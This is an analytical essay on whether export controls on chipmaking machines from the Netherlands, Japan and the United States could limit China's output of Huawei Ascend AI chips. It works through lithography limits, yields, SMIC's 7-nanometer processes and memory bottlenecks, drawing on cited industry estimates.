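# Limiting China's production of AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend through controls on chipmaking equipment

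## What an AI chip is made of and which machines make it

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Factories in China make them largely with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The governments of all three countries already forbid some sales of these machines to Chinese buyers, and they could forbid more. Would that limit the number of AI chips China makes, and how soon? Demand for Chinese chips will probably grow in the meantime. Shares in Ascend's suppliers and in Chinese equipment makers jumped in late November 2026 because investors expected tighter American export rules to push Chinese AI developers toward domestic chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

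Supporters of restriction usually argue that it protects an American lead in computing power, which AI developers need both to train better models and to run them for many users. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris McGuire treated chipmaking machines as the basis of that lead, because a ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China achieves little once China can make equally good ones. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, said the best American AI chips were five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI put the ratio at nearly seven in 2026. Some critics reply that controls spur China to build its own machines, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China's policy of self-reliance in chips dates from 2014, four years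 before the American controls began to tighten.

### The parts of an Ascend chip

An AI chip is sold as a package containing several pieces of silicon, called dies. A factory builds many copies of a circuit at once on a wafer, a thin silicon disk, and then cuts the wafer into dies. According to Epoch AI, the logic dies do the computing, while stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them store data and feed it in. Each HBM stack is made of dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. It exchanges data with the logic through thousands of wires. These are too fine and too close together for a circuit board, so the logic and memory sit on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon that carries only wiring.

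A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) announced the 950 in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, but he left the number of dies unclear, referring only to "the same Ascend 950 Die" for both versions of the chip. For *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) ran the same memory-reading test on every core of a working chip and compared the timings address by address. They found that the cores fell into two groups, one for each die.

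Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield, the share of them that work. Many of the 910C's logic dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in contract chipmaking, whereas the 950 depends far more on SMIC, a less advanced Chinese rival. If defects fall at random on a wafer with density D, a die of area A has no defects with a probability of about e^(−DA). If D is 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a round number used for illustration and not measured at any factory, a die of 665 square millimeters has a 26% chance of working and one of 400 has a 45% chance. A wafer 300 millimeters across has room, ignoring its edge, for about 106 of the larger dies, of which 28 would work, or 177 of the smaller, of which 79 would work. The real loss is probably smaller for both sizes, because Huawei uses some imperfect dies. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950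 with different core counts and amounts of memory, and they concluded that Huawei sorts both its logic dies and its memory stacks by quality and pairs the weaker dies with the weaker stacks.

The two versions of the 950 differ in their memory. The 950PR is for processing a user's prompt and for recommendation systems, while the 950DT is for generating the answer and for training. The table combines Xu's specifications with Epoch AI's estimates.

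| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | two, about 665 mm² each | two, about 400 mm² each | two, about 400 mm² each |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Type of memory | foreign HBM | Huawei's HiBL 1.0 | Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 |

Xu called both of Huawei's memories HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR and suspects that the chip uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and in a photograph said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM. Huawei had not disclosed how it makes the memory or which packaging it uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*. If Epoch AI is right, a shortage of HBM would limit production of the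 950DT but leave the 950PR largely unaffected.

The Ascend 960 is due in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Xu had promised it for the last quarter of that year, but Huawei has since moved its next chips forward by several quarters (Shilov, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, 2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's logic on the same process as the 950's. If so, most of the promised doubling in performance must come from larger dies or more dies per package, and either would require more wafer area and machine time per chip.

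### The companies behind the parts

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and has so far bought most of its manufacturing from others. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the logic dies made in China at the 7-nanometer node. A node is a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Huawei is also building its own chip factories, or fabs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of tools for these fabs, partly to copy the tools. A third possible source of logic dies is Huali, a unit of the Shanghai chipmaking group Hua Hong. McGuire lists Huali as developing a 7-nanometer process.

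Huawei is turning to CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, for memory, but CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Two Chinese packaging companies, JCET and Tongfu, are building capacity to stack CXMT's dies.

Until recently, much of an Ascend chip came from abroad. The research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Restrictions on China's access to chipmaking machines could not limit the supply of those parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026. Once they run out, the number of Ascend chips will depend on machines inside China, apart from any chips made with smuggled parts.

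### A wafer's path through the fab

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Most of those steps are part of a cycle that the fab repeats layer by layer, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together. Each stage has only a few leading equipment makers, and *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation of the industry by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, sets out what each company sells.

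The cycle begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator, metal or other material over the whole wafer. For the most demanding films, the machine adds one layer of atoms at a time. The main suppliers of deposition machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

Next the fab marks out where that film should stay. A coating machine, typically from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive chemical called resist over the wafer. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate and a set of lenses to print the circuit pattern in the resist, one small field at a time. ASML, a Dutch company, has about 83% of the lithography market. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon sell mainly machines for older nodes. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns,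 and the Dutch government has never let it ship them to China. The best lithography machine Chinese fabs can buy is the immersion scanner, a deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine that prints through a layer of water. To reach 7 nanometers with it, they have to use multipatterning, which forms a single fine layer in several passes.

After a developing machine has washed away the unwanted resist, an etching machine uses a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to remove the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The etching must stop at the right depth across billions of features. Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials all sell etching machines. At some stages an ion implanter also fires charged atoms into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials sells implanters too, and its range covers almost everything except lithography and resist coating.

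Fabs clean wafers between these steps because a stray particle can ruin a die. Lam and Tokyo Electron sell machines that wash wafers in chemical baths. KLA, the third large American toolmaker, specializes in inspection and measuring machines, which check that each layer has the right dimensions and lies exactly over the one below. Without these machines, a fab cannot tell which of several hundred steps is spoiling its dies, so they directly affect yield.

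DRAM wafers go through the same cycle in a memory fab. To make HBM, the manufacturer also drills vertical connections through each die and stacks the dies. A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory on the interposer.

Every wafer has to pass through every kind of machine, so the scarcest kind limits the output of the whole line. A government that wants to limit a fab's output can therefore choose which machines to restrict, and the best choices are those that China finds hardest to make itself.

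### What the machines cost and who sells them

McGuire and IAPS both estimate that chipmaking tools account for 70–80% of the cost of a new advanced fab. IAPS estimates that the fab costs $10–20 billion, which implies $7–16 billion of tools. Many machines cost $5–10 million each, and an EUV machine costs nearly $400 million. China can put up fab buildings quickly, but they can't produce chips until the tools are installed.

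Five companies supply most of this equipment: ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The House Select Committee estimated their share of the world market at 80–85% by comparing their combined 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion with worldwide equipment sales of $117.1 billion, which gives 83%. The revenue figure includes payments for servicing, so their share of machine sales alone may be somewhat lower. Between them, three governments have authority over the headquarters of all five companies.

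The five companies also depend on Chinese customers, who spent $38 billion with them in 2024, or 39% of their revenue. The Chinese share was as high as 44% at Tokyo Electron and was 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to the committee's figures as given in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

China also has its own toolmakers. The one closest to Ascend is SiCarrier, in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues say Huawei created it to copy foreign tools, while the House Select Committee describes it as a state-owned company with heavy support from Huawei. On both accounts, SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei and can learn from the foreign machines Huawei buys.

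### New machines and the installed base

A fab keeps its machines for many years. SMIC and CXMT already have tens of billions of dollars' worth, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The installed base, meaning the tools at work in Chinese fabs, shrinks as tools fail and grows as fabs add more. A ban on sales can limit the additions, while a ban on servicing (repairs, spare parts and software support from the toolmaker) can increase the failures.

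Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Chinese fabs have 100 scanners, add 20 a year and lose 2% a year to breakdowns. After three years they have about 153. If a sales ban ends the additions, they have about 94, so the ban prevents growth but leaves most of their existing capacity in place. If a servicing ban also raises the yearly losses to 20%, they have about 51. Stockpiles delay the effect of a sales ban, because a fab can keep installing machines it bought beforehand. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected restrictions.

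The House Select Committee predicted that China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt" without the five companies' yearly sales. But production would halt only if the existing machines also stopped working, which is why the committee's further proposal to restrict servicing matters so much. McGuire made a more careful prediction that China could maintain its existing 7-nanometer production for the foreseeable future if servicing continues, but that this production would decline if servicing stops. He thought Chinese fabs probably could not keep ASML's DUV machines running without ASML's help, but he gave no failure rates for estimating how fast they would lose them.

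## How older lithography machines print 7-nanometer chips

An immersion scanner cannot print the finest layers of a 7-nanometer chip in one exposure. The name "7-nanometer" is only a label, and no part of the chip measures 7 nanometers. Pitch, the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next, is a better guide to feature size. The finest metal wires have a pitch of 64 nanometers on TSMC's 16-nanometer process, 40 on its 7-nanometer process and 28 on its 5-nanometer process, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (2023).

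### The resolution limit

Engineers estimate the finest pattern a scanner can print with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighboring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the angle of the light. Fabs can lower k₁ through better engineering, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure.

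An immersion scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Water between the lens and the wafer gives it a numerical aperture of 1.35, compared with 0.93 for the best dry machines. The smallest half-pitch it can theoretically print in one exposure is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nanometers, or a pitch of about 71. Arnold, in *EUV Lithography*, puts the practical limit at a half-pitch of about 40 nanometers, or a pitch of 80.

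EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the EUV scanners in general use have a numerical aperture of 0.33, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. Their limit is a half-pitch of 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nanometers, or a pitch of about 20 nanometers.

A 7-nanometer chip has a 40-nanometer pitch, or a half-pitch of 20 nanometers. An EUV scanner can print this with a k₁ of 0.49, almost twice the minimum, which leaves the fab plenty of room for error. An immersion scanner would need a k₁ of 0.14, which is physically impossible, so a fab using one has to build the layer out of coarser patterns.

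### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest method divides the lines between two masks, the patterned plates that the light shines through. The fab prints every other line at a pitch of 80 nanometers and etches those lines into a hard film. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the remaining lines in the gaps and etches again. The method depends on aligning the second exposure with the first. If the second set of lines lands 2 nanometers too far to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nanometers wide will alternate between 18 and 22.

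For dense parallel lines, fabs can avoid the second alignment by using a method called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch, and an etching machine turns them into ridges.
2. A deposition machine covers the ridges, tops and sides, with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each ridge.
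4. Another etch removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls in place of each one.
5. A final etch copies the pattern of walls into the layer below.

The wafer now has twice as many lines as the scanner printed, after only one exposure. In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the thin walls as the new ridges, which gives four lines for each one printed. That adds another deposition and at least two more etches. Arnold puts the smallest possible half-pitch at 20 nanometers with double patterning and 10 with quadruple patterning.

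Both versions produce only long parallel lines, and a circuit also needs breaks in them. The fab makes the breaks with further exposures, which it must align with the lines. For a 32-nanometer metal layer, the Belgian research institute imec considered using four immersion exposures, one for the lines (with quadruple patterning) and three for the breaks. Replacing those three with one EUV exposure would cut the cost of the whole wafer by 20%, according to Semiconductor Digest. In 2014, ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, told eeNews Europe that some layers of a 7-nanometer chip could need up to 13 passes through an immersion scanner. ASML was then trying to persuade chipmakers to buy EUV machines, so his figure is best taken as a worst case.

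The extra exposures lengthen production. Jones (2018) estimated in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* that one EUV exposure replaces three or more optical ones, and that each exposure and its related processing add about a day and a half. At that rate, a wafer that needs 80 exposures spends about four months in the fab. Engineers who change an early step may wait most of that time to learn whether the change increased the number of working dies.

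Using more masks also causes more errors in where the edges of each feature fall. Jones estimated that a single EUV exposure could improve edge placement by up to 90%. Self-aligned patterning has a similar problem called pitch walking, in which the gaps between the finished lines become uneven if the ridges or the film are slightly too thick.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that making a 5-nanometer chip without EUV raises lithography costs by 55–60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total rises by roughly 17–18%, which they rounded to 20%. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*, give a higher figure, citing a press report that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. Neither increase would stop a company with heavy state support.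 Defective dies could cost SMIC much more, because each added step could spoil a wafer it has already spent months on.

With multipatterning, a fab also needs more deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection machines to process the same number of wafers. A Chinese 7-nanometer line therefore depends more on American and Japanese equipment than an EUV line of the same size would.

### SMIC's N+2, N+3 and N+4

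SMIC's first 7-nanometer process, N+1, was in production by 2022. Its second, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip in 2023. Epoch AI expects SMIC to use the third, N+3, for the logic dies of both the Ascend 950 and the 960.

The best public measurements of N+3 come from a phone chip, the Kirin 9030. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through one and measured its layers under an electron microscope. They did the same with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7-nanometer technology that uses some EUV. They calculated density from the size of two standard building blocks of logic circuits, which gave about 113 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3 and about 108 million for N6.

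So SMIC has slightly surpassed the density of N6 without EUV, but with a harder process. The finest metal layer on N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nanometers, which takes quadruple patterning, while the corresponding layer on N6 has a pitch of about 40 and needs only double patterning. The lines in the N+3 layer alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nanometers because of how SMIC made them. SMIC also appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors. It prints a pattern with a pitch of 128 nanometers and ends up with fins at a pitch of 32.

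The next two metal layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometers and need only double patterning. For the 38-nanometer layer, the scanner has to print lines at a pitch of 76 nanometers, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.27. The limit is 0.25, so SMIC has little room to shrink the pitch further with double patterning.

This is the main difficulty with N+4. Ahmad and Wagner worked out a plausible design for it, with shorter circuit cells and a pitch of about 35 nanometers in one of those two metal layers. Double patterning that layer would require printing lines at a pitch of 70 nanometers, slightly finer than an immersion scanner can resolve, so it would need quadruple patterning too. They expect the other layer to need it as well, unless SMIC accepts less flexible wiring. The design would fit about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the same as the 5-nanometer process TSMC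 has sold since 2020. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner think the step to N+4 will be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, and will probably take longer and cost more.

SMIC's progress has been somewhat slower than Patel, Ahmad and Xie predicted. In 2023 they expected N+3 to arrive in 2025 or 2026 as a true 5-nanometer process, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimeter. N+3 arrived in 2025, but with a lower density. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places it well short of the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

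Much less is known about yield. Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard from sources in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, roughly twice as many as TSMC's comparable processes. They called this hearsay, but they also pointed to clean structures in photographs of the chip and small differences in performance between phones. Other observers claimed a yield of 10%. For N+3, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" because the metal lines are so close together, according to Tom's Hardware.

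Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometer process. A yield percentage is hard to interpret without the size of the die. If random defects are the only cause of failure, a 20% yield means 0.4 defects per square centimeter for a 400-square-millimeter Ascend die but almost 1.2 for a 137-square-millimeter phone chip.

SMIC may not remain the only Chinese company with these processes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is reluctantly licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders.

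### How many wafers the scanners could print

Chinese companies bought large numbers of immersion scanners before controls tightened. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that ASML shipped 129 of them worldwide in 2024 and that about 90 went to China. They conclude that these 90 machines alone "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts." They don't give a period for that figure, but their calculation uses a scanner's annual capacity.

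ASML raised the speed of its NXT:1980Di scanner from 250 to 275 wafers an hour because multipatterning required more exposures, according to *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016). At that speed, a machine that never stopped would make 275 × 24 × 365 = 2.4 million exposure passes a year, and 90 machines would make about 217 million.

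In practice, scanners sometimes stop, and they often run below their rated speed. ASML's entry in the equipment directory eTesters lists more than 6,000 wafers a day for its latest immersion machines, while running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour would yield 6,600. Patel, Ahmad and Xie assumed only 165 wafers an hour, because a fab that needs sharp patterns may expose each wafer for longer. If the machines achieved 70% of the maximum, an illustrative figure, they would make about 152 million passes a year.

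Estimates of how many of those passes a 7-nanometer wafer needs range from 34 to more than 80. Van den Brink forecast in 2014 that it would take 34 immersion steps without EUV, or nine steps on an EUV machine, according to a news report quoted in the forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. Patel, Ahmad and Xie counted about 60 lithography layers in SMIC's process, about 40 of them critical, and cautiously assumed that all 60 need a modern immersion scanner. Samuel Wang, an analyst at Gartner, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges* (2016) that a 7-nanometer wafer could need more than 80 passes.

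| Immersion passes per wafer | Basis | Wafers per year from 90 scanners | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | van den Brink's forecast | 4.5 million | 370,000 |
| 60 | Patel, Ahmad and Xie's cautious assumption | 2.5 million | 210,000 |
| 80 | Wang's total, all done on immersion scanners | 1.9 million | 160,000 |

Wang's figure of 80 steps includes the coarse layers that a fab can print on older machines, so it is probably too high for immersion passes alone. It also includes the extra exposures from multipatterning. Fedasiuk and Torres treat 80 as the number of steps before doubling or quadrupling the exposures for critical layers, so they count those extra exposures twice.

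If lithography were the only limit, "several million" would be a fair estimate for 60 or fewer passes, but it is far too high for the number of chips China could actually make. Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard in 2023 that SMIC's first 7-nanometer fab would have 15 immersion scanners, and calculated a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. A rumor in China put it at 50,000. These figures are three years old and SMIC has probably expanded since, but even the rumored capacity is less than a quarter of the 210,000 wafers a month in the table.

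One reason for the gap is that the 90 scanners went to many companies, including makers of memory and of less advanced chips. Another is the cost of the other equipment a fab needs. Wang estimated that each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity at 7 nanometers requires $160 million of equipment. At that price, capacity for 210,000 wafers a month would cost about $34 billion, nearly as much as Chinese customers spent with the five largest toolmakers in 2024 on equipment for all types of chips. Fedasiuk and Torres value the 90 scanners at $5–7 billion, so using them all for 7-nanometer chips would have required at least another $27 billion of tools.

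Market conditions in 2026 also suggest that 7-nanometer capacity is scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate limit on China's effort to replace Nvidia than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure covers all of SMIC's fabs, so it doesn't show how busy the 7-nanometer lines were.

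### How many wafers Huawei needs

The number of wafers needed to make a given number of Ascend chips depends mostly on yield, the share of dies that work. Yield is about e^(−DA) for a die of area A with D defects per square centimeter. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters. That implies a D of 0.26, at which a die of 800 square millimeters would have a yield of only 12%. Both figures depend on the 70% yield, which is assumed rather than measured.

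At the same D, 18% of the Ascend 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies would work, as would 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, by a standard approximation that subtracts incomplete dies at the edge. Each wafer would yield about 14 good dies for the 910C or 51 for the 950. Each chip uses two dies, so Huawei would need 3 million good dies to make the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. The table also includes results for N+2's rumored defect density and for a pessimistic value of 0.5, chosen for illustration.

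| Defects per cm² | Yield of 910C dies | Wafers for 1.5 million 910Cs | Yield of 950 dies | Wafers for 1.5 million 950s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (rumor for N+2, 2023) | 39% | 95,000 | 57% | 37,000 |
| 0.26 (from Epoch AI's example) | 18% | 211,000 | 35% | 59,000 |
| 0.50 (pessimistic) | 4% | 1,040,000 | 14% | 155,000 |

By shrinking the dies, Huawei cut the number of wafers it needs by more than two-thirds in the middle case, and the reduction is larger when the manufacturing process is worse.

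Epoch AI expects the 1.5 million chips to consist of about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. In the middle case, that mix would take about 103,000 wafers if SMIC made every die, and fewer if Huawei still has dies from TSMC. Huawei can also save wafers by selling some imperfect dies in weaker versions of the chip, but it loses good dies when packaging fails. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model, packaging failures alone would raise the 103,000 wafers to about 128,000.

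A fab with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month could process that many in a little over four months. But Ascend chips share that capacity with Huawei's Kirin phone chips, and other Chinese designers of AI chips want it too. At the assumed 70% yield, a wafer holds about 320 good Kirin dies, so 30 million phones would take about 93,000 wafers, almost as many as the year's Ascend chips would need before packaging losses.

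Ascend production itself requires few scanners. At 60 passes per wafer, 128,000 wafers require about 7.7 million passes, and a scanner running at 70% of its maximum makes about 1.7 million a year, so five scanners would be enough. Even the worst case in the table, with 1.5 million of the older 910Cs and only 4% of their dies working, would take about 37 scanners before packaging losses. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China has several hundred. These figures support their conclusion that China already has enough scanners to print the 1.6 million logic dies they give as Huawei's 2026 target. A ban on further sales could not prevent production on that scale unless yields were far worse than these or the existing scanners stopped working.

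## How many Ascend chips China makes and what limits the number

China's scanners can print more logic dies than Huawei plans to use, yet customers can't get as many Ascend chips as they want. Output depends on which of three supplies runs out first: good logic dies, memory or packaging capacity. As a formula:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the plants can assemble)

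An Ascend 910C takes two logic dies and eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Suppose that in one year Huawei has 3 million good dies, 4 million stacks and enough packaging capacity for 1 million packages. The dies would be enough for 1.5 million packages, but the memory for only 500,000. If the packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that work, is 80%, Huawei gets 400,000 chips. Doubling the number of stacks would raise output to 800,000, but a restriction that halved the supply of logic dies would not reduce that year's output, because the remaining dies would still be enough for 750,000 packages.

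### Foreign dies and foreign memory in 2024 and 2025

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which have one logic die, while 653,000 of the chips forecast for 2025 were 910Cs, which have two. Epoch AI also estimates production in 2025 at about 800,000.

Huawei got Ascend dies from TSMC despite American rules that bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made there. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, a stock they call a "die bank."

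That die bank could have supplied every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Those shipments contained between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.5–2.8 million dies. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some of them, but McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC may have made few or none. The shipments are therefore poor evidence of how many good dies SMIC can make.

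Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by about the middle of 2026 and SMIC to replace it without difficulty. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Huawei's foreign memory came from a stockpile too. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced a ban on selling advanced HBM to China and gave suppliers until December 31 to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chipmakers, and Chinese buyers had been reading about the coming ban for months. In all, China acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

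It is less clear that memory limited production in 2025. Patel and colleagues thought that it did, and that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 chips that year with enough HBM. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had enough stockpiled memory at the end of 2025 for another 280,000 910Cs. If so, Huawei either saved that memory on purpose or could not package it fast enough. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News in September 2025, gives some evidence of a packaging problem. People familiar with Huawei's plans said that putting two dies in one package was difficult, and that this partly explained the persistent shortage of 910Cs.

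### Why output rose in 2026 when a fall was expected

Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected the foreign HBM to run out and CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory. That is an upper limit, because it would take nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity. At 14 good 910C dies per wafer, the middle case in the earlier yield table, 60,000 wafers a month would supply 5 million chips a year and leave nothing for phones or other AI chip designers.

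Epoch AI added up the sources of memory and estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026, at least five times that forecast.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary (non-HBM) memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from earlier years | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in during 2026 | 80,000 |

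Patel and colleagues were about right on domestic HBM, since Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is close to their range. They underestimated total output because Huawei found other memory for another 1.26 million chips. About 60% of these are 950PRs, which Huawei appears to have designed around memory that CXMT could already make in quantity.

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and rejected it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei uses it in the 950PR, which is designed mainly for processing prompts. This step takes many calculations for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory reduces speed relatively little. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

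The 950PR thus adds to supply, but it is less useful than the 910C for much of the work that AI companies need done, and it has less computing power. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. A 950 is worth about 0.5 H100s and a 910C about 0.8. Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents. If a 910B is worth half a 910C, the 2025 output of 805,000 chips comes to about 580,000 H100-equivalents. Total computing power therefore rises by about 50% from 2025 to 2026, while the number of chips rises by 86%.

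A forecast based on a single bottleneck can go wrong if the company changes its product or how it makes it, and Huawei changed its product. Forecasts of how much a ban on one kind of chipmaking tool would cut output can go wrong for the same reason. Huawei may find it hard to avoid the bottleneck this way again, though, because Epoch AI sees no sign in its published specifications through 2029 that later chips will use slower memory, and the leftover foreign HBM can be used only once.

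### How firm the 2026 estimate is

Half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's own shipping plan. In March, two insiders said Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Mass production was to start in April and full shipments in the second half of the year, so Huawei would have had to ship roughly 125,000 a month from July. Epoch AI checked that CXMT made enough ordinary memory for this plan, but not whether Huawei met its schedule. It also notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of 1.5 million planned shipments, but this is weak confirmation because both figures depend on what Huawei expects.

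Epoch AI estimates how many more 910Cs Huawei can make by subtracting the stacks it has used from the stacks it obtained. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for the 20% of packages that fail, these chips used 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Small changes to the assumptions change the estimate a lot. If Huawei got 70% of the foreign stacks, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 more 910Cs instead of 280,000.

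Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated it from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It treated any revenue above their normal level as smuggling and converted that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

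For domestic HBM, the main uncertainty is timing. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT's HBM capacity would grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the growth. These two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded earlier in the year than Epoch AI assumes, or if packaging takes less time, Huawei could have made many more 950DTs. If Epoch AI is right, most of the benefit of CXMT's 2026 expansion will come in 2027.

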